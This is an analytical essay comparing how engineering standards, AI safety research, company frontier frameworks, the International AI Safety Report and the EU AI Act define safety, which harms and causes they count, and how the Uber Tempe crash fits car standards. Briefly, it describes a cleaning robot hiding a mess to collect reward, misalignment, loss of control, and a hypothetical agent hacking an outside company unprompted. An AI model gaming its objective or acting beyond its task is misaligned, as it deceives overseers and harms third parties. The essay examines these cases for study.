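# Narrow and broad definitions of safety in AI and in defence

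## What "safety" means to engineers and to AI researchers

Safety has a settled technical meaning in engineering. Engineers call a machine or a plant safe when its risk of causing injury or damage stays within a level society tolerates. "AI safety" is a younger term for research and policy on the harms of artificial intelligence, and its users disagree about its scope. Some use it for any harm that an AI system causes. Others use it for catastrophes, above all the loss of human control over very capable systems. Still others treat it as ordinary safety engineering for a new kind of software. Armed forces also use the word "safety", although weapons are meant to do harm.

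People usually describe these differences by calling one definition narrow and another broad. These labels mislead when applied to a whole definition, because a standard may count few kinds of harm yet cover an entire factory, including its workers and maintenance. Scope matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a research field influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments listen to when making policy.

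### The engineering vocabulary

Engineers took their basic terms from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The common reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which explains how to deal with safety when writing technical standards. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), or IEC 61508, applies the same ideas to control systems such as railway signals and emergency shutdowns at chemical plants. Most of its basic definitions come from an earlier edition of Guide 51, so the definitions in the two documents differ mainly in wording.

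One machine can illustrate all the terms. In an introductory guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts to clean the blade. A vegetable cutter in a canteen kitchen would be an example.

Harm, in Guide 51, is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. At the cutter it is a hurt hand, anything from a bruise to an amputation. (IEC 61508 speaks of "physical injury", while the 2014 edition of Guide 51 has no such adjective. That leaves a little more room for psychological injury, but neither definition mentions discrimination or lost privacy.)

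A hazard is a potential source of harm. The spinning blade is a hazard even when the kitchen is empty.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the cutter, these are how often the cook lifts the cover, whether the blade fails to stop, and whether the cook can pull their hand away in time. A cook who cleans the blade many times a day runs a higher risk than one who cleans it once a month, even though the blade and the possible wound are the same.

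Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Guide 51 notes that employers can often control risks at work through training and equipment that households lack. A cutter that is acceptable among trained staff might therefore be unacceptable in a home with small children.

Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A cutter is safe once its risk has been reduced to a tolerable level, even if the blade is as sharp as before.

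To reduce risk, Guide 51 puts design changes first, guards second and instructions to the user last, since guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. A vegetable cutter needs its blade, so the example relies on a guard. When the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, a circuit cuts the power and applies a brake, and the blade has to stop within one second. Engineers must then decide how dependable this mechanism should be. IEC 61508 has four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels, and IEC's guide assigns this one to level 2.

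The levels have a simple arithmetic behind them. IEC (2022) gives the case of a danger that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A level 1 safety function reduces the frequency of such an event by a factor of between 10 and 100. With a factor of 80, the result is

(1/10 per year) ÷ 80 = 1/800 per year,

or one death in about 800 years. The severity has not changed, because the accident still kills when it happens. Level 2 covers factors from 100 to 1,000, and level 4 goes up to 100,000. Whether one death in 800 years is good enough is a question about tolerable risk, and no calculation of this kind settles it.

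The everyday sense of "safe" is stricter than the technical one. ISO/IEC warn that the public often misunderstands the word to mean protected from all hazards. They advise standards writers to avoid it where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The technical meaning goes back to at least 1986. In the first edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC took the phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" from a guide of that year. Carmakers use a variant, the absence of unreasonable risk, which Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, treat as equivalent in substance.

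The list of harms is short, but engineers define the system broadly. The IEC holds that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without considering the whole system and its environment. The cutter's safety function includes the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake, and IEC 61508 also includes any critical action by a human operator. Guide 51 covers a product from design to disposal and asks designers to allow for predictable misuse, including by children and elderly people. The IEC treats deliberate attack more narrowly. In the coming third edition of IEC 61508, it asks engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but otherwise leaves the subject to separate security standards.

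AI is only now entering this vocabulary. In a draft of the third edition, IEC (2025) added definitions for classes of AI software, and the part on software requirements reached the IEC stage of formal approval in June 2026. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a technical reason why AI fits this vocabulary awkwardly. Conventional software safety relies on control rules that people wrote explicitly, but a machine learning system acquires its rules from data and stores them as numerical weights that people cannot readily interpret. The system's purpose may also be unclear. A vegetable cutter has one job, whereas developers often present a general-purpose model as suitable for almost anything, so an engineer has to establish how the model will be used before listing the hazards.

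### How "AI safety" acquired several meanings

The phrase "AI safety" originated outside engineering standards. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces its early prominence to the mid-2000s and to worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and about superintelligence, which would surpass them. The aim was to keep such systems controllable and beneficial.

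In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers gave the term a more practical content. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, and they sorted its possible failures by origin:

- The designer gives the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that way is faster, or it covers a mess with something it cannot see through and collects its reward for a clean room.
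- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, yet it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security and fairness but left these subjects out because they considered them a different class of problem. They also avoided arguments based on superintelligence, because they thought such scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. Their definition covers only harm caused by unintended behaviour, but it includes almost any such harm, even a broken vase.

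The older meaning remained in use alongside this one, sometimes in the same paragraph. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by long-term risks from AGI and then cites *Concrete Problems* as its landmark paper. A later survey of unsolved problems by Hendrycks and colleagues widened the 2016 agenda in one respect, adding the monitoring of deployed systems and the safety of their surroundings. But it also emphasized long-term risks and rare, extreme ones, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note.

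Governments took up the term in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that the British government's discussion paper for the summit listed societal harms, including bias and labour market disruption, as well as misuse and loss of control. This list goes well beyond the cleaning robot and Guide 51, though whether it is an improvement is disputed. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 likewise includes malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

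AI companies were meanwhile writing internal rules on safety. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, list dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that apply once a model has them. Companies test models for these capabilities using capability evaluations. In these frameworks, "safety" refers mostly to a handful of very severe outcomes, and a chatbot that treats job applicants unfairly would normally fall under another policy.

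Unfair treatment of that sort is a central subject of AI ethics, the research community that studies discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. Part of this community is known as FAccT, short for fairness, accountability and transparency. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that AI safety researchers often treat this work as marginal to their field, even though many of them would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI. They count Amodei and colleagues among the supporters of that broad view, which seems too generous because the 2016 paper explicitly sets fairness and privacy aside. Part of AI ethics also concerns who may legitimately hold power over others, a question that remains even when nobody is harmed.

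### Five choices inside a definition

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, the safety researcher Habli (2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and then examines the phrase term by term. Nearly every term requires a decision, and these groups' definitions of safety differ on five of those decisions.

1. Which harms count? Guide 51 stops at health, property and the environment. Habli observes that the discussion of AI safety now extends to discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions.
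2. Which causes count? The cutter can injure a cook because the brake wears out, because the cook has wedged the switch to save time, or because somebody sabotaged it. For AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misuse, where people do harm on purpose, and from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
3. Where does the system end? An analyst may examine the switch, or the switch together with the cook and a rota that leaves too little time for cleaning. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out, the 2016 paper sorted failures by the step of the technical design process that went wrong. Habli goes much further out, to hospitals that lean on AI because they are short of staff.
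4. How much risk is tolerable, and who accepts it? Habli wants the people whom a risk affects, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Under the US military's standard, by contrast, the authority that buys a system accepts the risk that remains, as Braun and colleagues report.
5. What counts as evidence? Freedom from unacceptable risk is hardly ever certain, so developers can only claim it with some degree of confidence. Habli recommends the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

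The table applies these choices to the engineering standards and to catastrophe-focused AI safety. It simplifies both, and some researchers will not recognise their own views in it.

| Choice | Engineering standards (Guide 51, IEC 61508) | Catastrophe-focused AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harms: kinds | Few: health, property, environment | Few: chiefly mass death and loss of human control |
| Harms: severity | From a bruise upwards | Extreme only |
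| Causes | Failures, human error, predictable misuse; attacks mostly under separate standards | Misalignment, misuse by attackers, some accidents |
| System | Broad: equipment, operators and surroundings, from design to disposal | Usually the model and its developer's safeguards |
| Tolerable risk | A level that society accepts in the context | Often implicit in capability thresholds that companies set |
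| Evidence | Hazard analysis, risk assessment, targets for failure rates | Capability evaluations, theoretical argument |

Both columns cover a narrow range of harms, and they differ most in how severe those harms are and what counts as the system. AI ethics, by contrast, would cover many kinds of harm, a wide range of severity and a system that usually includes the institution using the software. These differences affect how useful a safety claim is to somebody else. A company may truthfully report that its model gave no meaningful help with weapons in testing. A hospital that wants to use the same model to sort emergency patients learns very little from that, because it needs to know how the model would work with its own patients and staff, and whether it would make mistakes far smaller than a catastrophe.

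## Which harms count as safety problems

Engineering standards count it as a safety problem when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, but not when a hiring tool marks down Black applicants. Most frontier safety frameworks deal with neither harm, while European law deals with both.

The engineers' list of health, property and the environment is the oldest. Fearnley and Habli explain that safety engineers have traditionally used "health" to mean bodily damage and severe psychological injury, such as death, fractures, burns and trauma. Engineers also study tiredness and distraction, since a pilot who faces an overcrowded cockpit display may react too late. The list grew out of discussions among customers, regulators, insurers and professional societies. It suits the machines they dealt with, such as nuclear power stations, which can poison a region but don't make decisions such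 as who gets a job.

### The lists of AI companies, experts and the EU

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in late 2025. The same few entries recur: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes control or speeds up its own development. OpenAI lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google's framework adds harmful manipulation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now includes loss of control, which its earlier framework omitted. Short lists also appear outside Western companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five dangers, including cyber offence, manipulation and strategic deception.

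Two companies include a wider range of harms. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent committee to approve any model with the highest of its five risk scores. This example has limited significance, because Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) state in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that the company is not currently developing frontier models. Cohere, which develops language models, includes harms from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as illegally discriminatory outputs or insecure code. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that elsewhere no threshold triggers safeguards when a model serves one racial group worse than another in decisions about housing or jobs.

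Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and sorts the risks under three headings:

- Malicious use: crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
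- Malfunctions: unreliable systems, including those that give misleading advice, and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI: effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

The 2025 edition also discussed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and a careful review of the evidence is most useful. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the broader concerns. Their shorter list still includes harms that are far from catastrophic, such as loneliness among some users of companion apps.

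The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the longest list of harms of the four, although it calls only some of them safety matters. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection alongside them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the definitions as amended in July 2026. A "serious incident" can be a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act keeps the engineers' narrower meaning of safety in its definition of a "safety component", which is a part that protects the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

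The European Union's July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. But they also expanded the list of prohibited practices to ten by adding bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers' reasons included human dignity, private life and lasting psychological harm.

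The Act does not apply to AI that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its long list of harms does not cover those caused by a system that only an army uses.

### Six events under four lists

Six events show where the lists differ. Suppose the first involves no AI and the other five involve a general-purpose model.

| Event | Engineering standards | Most frontier safety frameworks | International report, 2026 | EU AI Act |
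|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warhead explodes in storage | Yes: death and damage | No: no AI model | No: no AI model | No: no AI, and a military system |
| A hiring tool marks down Black applicants | No: no injury or damage | No, except at NVIDIA and Cohere | No: the 2026 edition omits bias | Yes: fundamental rights |
| A model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen | Yes as a harm, but attacks fall mostly under security standards | Yes | Yes: malicious use | Yes: public health and security |
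| An AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers | Only if people, property or the environment suffer | Yes in kind, but perhaps below the threshold | Yes: malfunction | Depends on the damage and the setting |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice and the patient falls ill | Yes: health | No, except perhaps at Cohere | Yes: unreliable system | Yes: health |
| A data centre's generators pollute a neighbourhood | Yes: health and environment | No | No: the 2026 edition omits the environment | Yes in its aims, doubtful in its definitions |

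The pathogen comes closest to agreement. Everybody regards an epidemic as a harm, and the engineers hesitate only because an attacker causes it.

Wrong medical advice is the event that most resembles the kitchen accident in IEC's guide, because in both cases an ordinary person gets hurt when a product fails in ordinary use. Most frontier frameworks still don't cover it because the harm is far too small. The hiring tool has even less coverage. It appears only on the EU's list, not on the other three, and even in the EU the protection is not yet complete. The *National Law Review*, a legal news site, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI in employment.

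The break-in is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the agent had a harmless task and attacked the company on its own initiative. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where nobody has a clear way of regaining control, so an agent that its operators soon shut down would count as an unreliable system. In a company framework, the break-in would be evidence of a dangerous capability, but the damage may fall well short of the severe harm that the thresholds describe. Under the AI Act, its classification depends largely on what the agent damaged. The Act also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether this exemption covers an agent that accidentally gets out of a laboratory test.

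The AI lists leave out the warhead explosion because of its cause, although nobody doubts the harm. If a general-purpose model had been running the store's cooling system, the explosion would fit the international report's category of malfunctions. The AI Act would still not cover it if the system served only the army.

The Act lists environmental protection among its aims, but it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system. The daily fumes from the data centre's generators hardly fit that definition, because the generators are running as their owner planned.

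### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the growth of the list with an idea from psychology. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam gave the name "concept creep" to the gradual widening of words for harm. One of his examples was "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for children deliberately and repeatedly attacking someone weaker. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or tormenting somebody online, and milder behaviour, such as a single hurtful act or one that nobody intended.

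Fearnley and Habli argue that AI safety has expanded beyond the engineering list of harms to include both new kinds of harm and milder ones. The new kinds include human extinction and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or propaganda that weakens trust in elections. The milder harms include anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots, whereas engineers used to count nothing less severe than trauma. They attribute this expansion largely to the technology. A program that talks to millions of people and adapts to each of them can affect them in ways that a railway signal cannot.

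Part of their evidence for the downward movement is weak. They quote the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems as referring to "physical or psychological harm", but the wording in force is "significant harm", which sets a minimum severity without specifying the kind of harm. Their other examples are better. Several groups of researchers have proposed that safety tests for language models measure effects on users' mental health.

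Extinction is also a strange example of sideways creep, because it is a harm to human health, which engineers have always counted as a safety problem, and only the scale is new. Fearnley and Habli answer that the term "existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs, and that does seem to be a different kind of harm.

The starting point of a history of safety affects which harms look like late additions. Extinction looks like one if the history starts with Guide 51, but if it starts with the early worries about superintelligence, the biased hiring tool does. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their account mixes change over time with a change of setting, from safety in general to AI safety. They describe well how the meaning of an engineering term broadened after it was applied to AI, but this doesn't establish which harms AI researchers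 should study.

They take no side on whether the widening is progress, and they name gains and costs. One gain is that risk assessors who look for many kinds of harm can see how the harms interact and where reducing one increases another. Another is clarity in safety cases. Once "safe" can mean several things, a developer has a reason to spell out which harms the argument covers and for whom the risk is acceptable. (A developer can also exploit the ambiguity and spell out nothing, so this gain depends on somebody insisting.)

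The first problem with a broad definition is that it gives the field too many duties. The field may do none of them well, and its name may stop meaning anything definite. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also describe a field split into factions, in which some researchers on safe and responsible AI don't want to be associated with the movements behind the concern about extinction.

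"Safetywashing" is the practice of presenting general improvements in a model as progress on safety. If correct medical answers count as safety, a company can report every gain in medical knowledge as a safety gain, even though the same knowledge may help someone poison people.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the long list on principle. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of how severe the harm is, when it might occur or which methods the researchers use. This covers all of the six events except the warhead. But research on how to explain decisions to rejected job applicants can fall outside AI safety, because an applicant may deserve an explanation even if giving it prevents no future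 harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower conceptions of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these two conceptions and their own broader one by whether each explains why the research that people already call AI safety belongs together, and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

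On the explanatory purpose, they note that much of the field's central work has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers make present-day models resist hostile inputs, train them on human preferences and study their inner workings. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. The Engineering Conception leaves out other work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

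This seems right about engineering but less convincing about catastrophe. A field can be defined by a distant goal. Biologists who study yeast to understand tumours, for example, are doing cancer research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such a link needs the further premise that lessons from today's models will carry over to later ones. Two teams might then run similar experiments, they argue, and only the team that professed this premise would count as doing AI safety. That is a fair complaint about gatekeeping, but it does not show that the catastrophic definition fails to explain what holds the field together.

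For the practical purpose, they imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The community with the broad definition ranks projects purely by how much harm they should prevent. The other two do the same but first discard everything that isn't about future catastrophes, or isn't engineering. Let S be the set of all projects that might reduce harm from AI, and C the part of S that concerns catastrophes. For the same budget,

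most harm preventable by choosing from S ≥ most harm preventable by choosing from C,

because every choice open to the catastrophe-focused community is open to the broad one as well.

The inequality is true, but it is of very little use for judging real institutions. It holds for a community that picks the best projects, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community does so. Real researchers also follow fashion, funding and whatever is easy to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, so a broad field may drift towards work on hiring tools and away from work on pathogens, whatever the merits of each. They reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it deserves. They suspect that it deserves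 no more than other work, but they give no estimate.

The comparison also covers only people inside AI safety and leaves out researchers on bias, who have their own conferences and journals. If AI safety researchers ignored hiring tools, the total effort on those tools would not necessarily fall.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that a field's boundaries affect whom governments consult still holds. It is a good reason for governments to invite people who study discrimination as well as specialists in catastrophe, which they can do without settling what "safety" means. It is a weaker reason for another of their recommendations, that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, because separate teams may be a sensible division of work.

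### The case for a short list

Supporters of a short list of harms cite the need for focus, the severity of the worst outcomes, and politics. Albergotti (2024) collected several of their arguments in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told him that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risks, made the milder request that people who worry about deepfakes use that word.

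Albergotti adds a comparison with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The comparison works because other American agencies deal with discrimination and pollution. A short list of safety problems does little damage when someone else handles the remaining harms. Bengio and colleagues at least point to other bodies that should do so.

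*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance. If a company didn't anticipate a danger when it wrote its list, it has no procedure for that danger and nobody responsible for it.

One argument is that extinction should come first because it would be worse than any amount of unfair hiring. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". His point is hard to deny, but risk combines severity with probability, and nobody can measure the probability of extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that societies may never agree on that probability, yet they can agree that self-driving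 cars should obey speed limits. She accepts that a focus on extinction can attract attention and money, but objects when it displaces other research or reduces public trust in the field.

Kasirzadeh also expects work on present-day failures to help people prepare for later dangers, as early aircraft inspections developed into today's airworthiness rules. Her analogy is weakest for extinction, because aviation became safe over decades of learning from accidents, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. But her argument holds up well for the many disasters that fall between a wrong dose and extinction.

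Discrimination can count as a safety problem even for someone who cares only about severe outcomes. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide for AI developers, lists correlated bias among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic, alongside weapons and loss of control. If thousands of firms screen applicants with the same biased model, the same people may find no work anywhere, whereas a prejudiced manager turns them away from only one firm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also includes inequality from biased outputs among the significant safety risks, next to cyberattacks.

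Silva and Oduro argue that whoever defines catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts as one, and that harm to Black people is usually put under the milder heading of bias. They mention an algorithm used in American health care that referred too few Black patients for extra care. A threshold based on mass death in a single event will miss deaths spread over many hospitals and years. Their larger claim, that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics, is much more contentious, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on it.

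The political argument for a narrow definition is that it protects work with bipartisan support from partisan disputes. Both parties support preventing biological weapons, but they disagree about diversity and content moderation. Someone who had attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI" if the term covered both kinds of issue. Advocates were already thinking of Google's Gemini model, which had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black.

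Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, rejected Albergotti's premise. In her reply to him, she said that the term had always had a broad meaning, first among academic researchers and then in technology companies' trust and safety teams. She said the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023, when it announced an AI Safety Institute concerned with technical problems of future systems. Her history leaves out the people who had long used the term for catastrophic risks. The British institute was also less narrow than she suggested. Fearnley and Habli quote its description of its work, which mentions biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy.

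Nelson's political reply is stronger. She named three broader harms that the US government counted under AI safety at the time: damage to young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and algorithmic surveillance of workers. She said addressing all three had some support in both parties, so a longer list need not be partisan. But her examples don't include racial bias, one of the subjects that Albergotti's sources expected to cause the trouble.

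## Which causes count: malfunction, misuse, attack and normal use

Two definitions of safety can list the same harms but cover different accidents, because they count different causes. For example, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, two safety standards for vehicle electronics, share their definitions of risk and safety, and both concern injury to people. If a car kills a pedestrian, the death falls under ISO 26262 when the cause was a failed brake controller, and under ISO 21448 when the software was working properly but misinterpreted the sensor data. If somebody hacked the car first, a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, applies.

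### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262, the carmakers' adaptation of IEC 61508, covers only hazards that result from "malfunctioning behaviour" (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). The malfunction can come from a random hardware failure, such as a burnt-out chip, or from a systematic one, such as a programming error present in every car of a model. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control the car. Together, the ratings set a level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements.

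Koopman and Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the standard measures a malfunction against the design intent, so a car that does exactly what its designers wanted counts as safe under it. In one of their cases, a manufacturer programmed its driving software to roll illegally through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It had to recall the cars even though nothing had malfunctioned.

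ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with cars that work as designed but whose design is not good enough. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. The designers may have overlooked a situation, or a sensor may not see far enough. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the weakness has no effect until a particular combination of circumstances, the triggering condition, activates it. A component then gives a wrong output, and the car behaves dangerously. For instance, a camera that cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky may work for years before the car meets such a lorry at noon.

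The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have expected. For example, a driver may stop watching the road because the car is steering, or believe that a function is on when it is off. The standard does not cover deliberate trickery. The final draft, excerpted in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for the driver's hands.

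These additions gave engineers more work. Under ISO 26262 they could stop once they had shown that the car followed its specification and coped with faults. ISO 21448 also requires them to question the specification, look for triggering conditions, and estimate the risk from dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. They use long road tests and simulation to make that estimate. If the risk is too high, they can improve the sensors, restrict where the function operates, or have it hand control back to the driver. They keep watching for problems after the cars are on the road. For misuse, *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) proposes putting people in a driving simulator to check that the display makes clear what the car is doing and what they need to do.

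ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), adds attack to the causes that count. Engineers identify assets, or things of value such as the software that controls the steering, then trace the paths by which an attacker could reach them and rate how easy each path is. According to SAE (2021), the engineering association that co-wrote the standard, they also assess how badly an attack could affect a road user. Much of the work comes after the sale because a software lock, unlike a sound brake design, may become useless on the day somebody publishes a new way to break it. Manufacturers therefore have to track vulnerabilities and respond to incidents until they end support for the car. The standard is voluntary, though ISO says that regulation is making it a de facto requirement.

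### A fatal crash without a fault

In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, here slightly shortened:

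| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Continued |
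| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. It had had plenty of room to stop. At 44 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared takes

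20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

once the brakes are fully on. The radar had picked her up from more than 100 metres away.

The software's design explains the delay. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movements, so she kept reappearing as a new object that had not moved. It also assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms, and after the pause the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. The car depended on its human operator in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

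ISO 26262 covers little of this crash. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. An engineer could argue that the repeated misclassification was unintended and therefore a malfunction, but the discarded records and the pause were design decisions. ISO 21448 fits far better. A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk triggered an insufficiency in the software, and the car behaved dangerously. The operator's inattention resembles foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 does not apply to the crash, since nobody attacked the car.

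The standards apply to the Uber crash only by analogy, because they are for production cars and the first version of ISO 21448 (2019) appeared ten months after the crash. But Uber later made two changes of the kind that ISO 21448 calls for, and checking for broken parts would not have led to either. The software now kept its record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, and the car braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

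### Accident, misuse and structure

AI policy sorts causes more coarsely. By 2019 it was common to divide the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a third kind of cause, which they called structural. A technology can change people's incentives and surroundings so that harm follows even when it works and its users mean well.

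Koopman and Widen give an example from cars, although they don't use the word "structural" for it. Suppose robotaxis are exactly as safe as human drivers. Travelling by car is much more dangerous than travelling by bus or train, so every passenger who leaves the train for a robotaxi takes on more risk. If passengers move M kilometres of travel a year from public transport, with a death rate of p per kilometre, to robotaxis, with a higher rate of r, then

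additional deaths per year = M × (r − p).

Normal use of robotaxis could increase total road deaths, without any malfunction, misuse or attack, if they draw passengers away from public transport. Public transport may also lose so much income that it cuts services, which pushes more people into cars. Whether total deaths rise depends on where the passengers come from, because robotaxis that are safer than human drivers would save lives by replacing private cars. The three car standards don't cover this risk, because each examines the vehicle and its supporting systems, and the risk exists even when every vehicle works properly.

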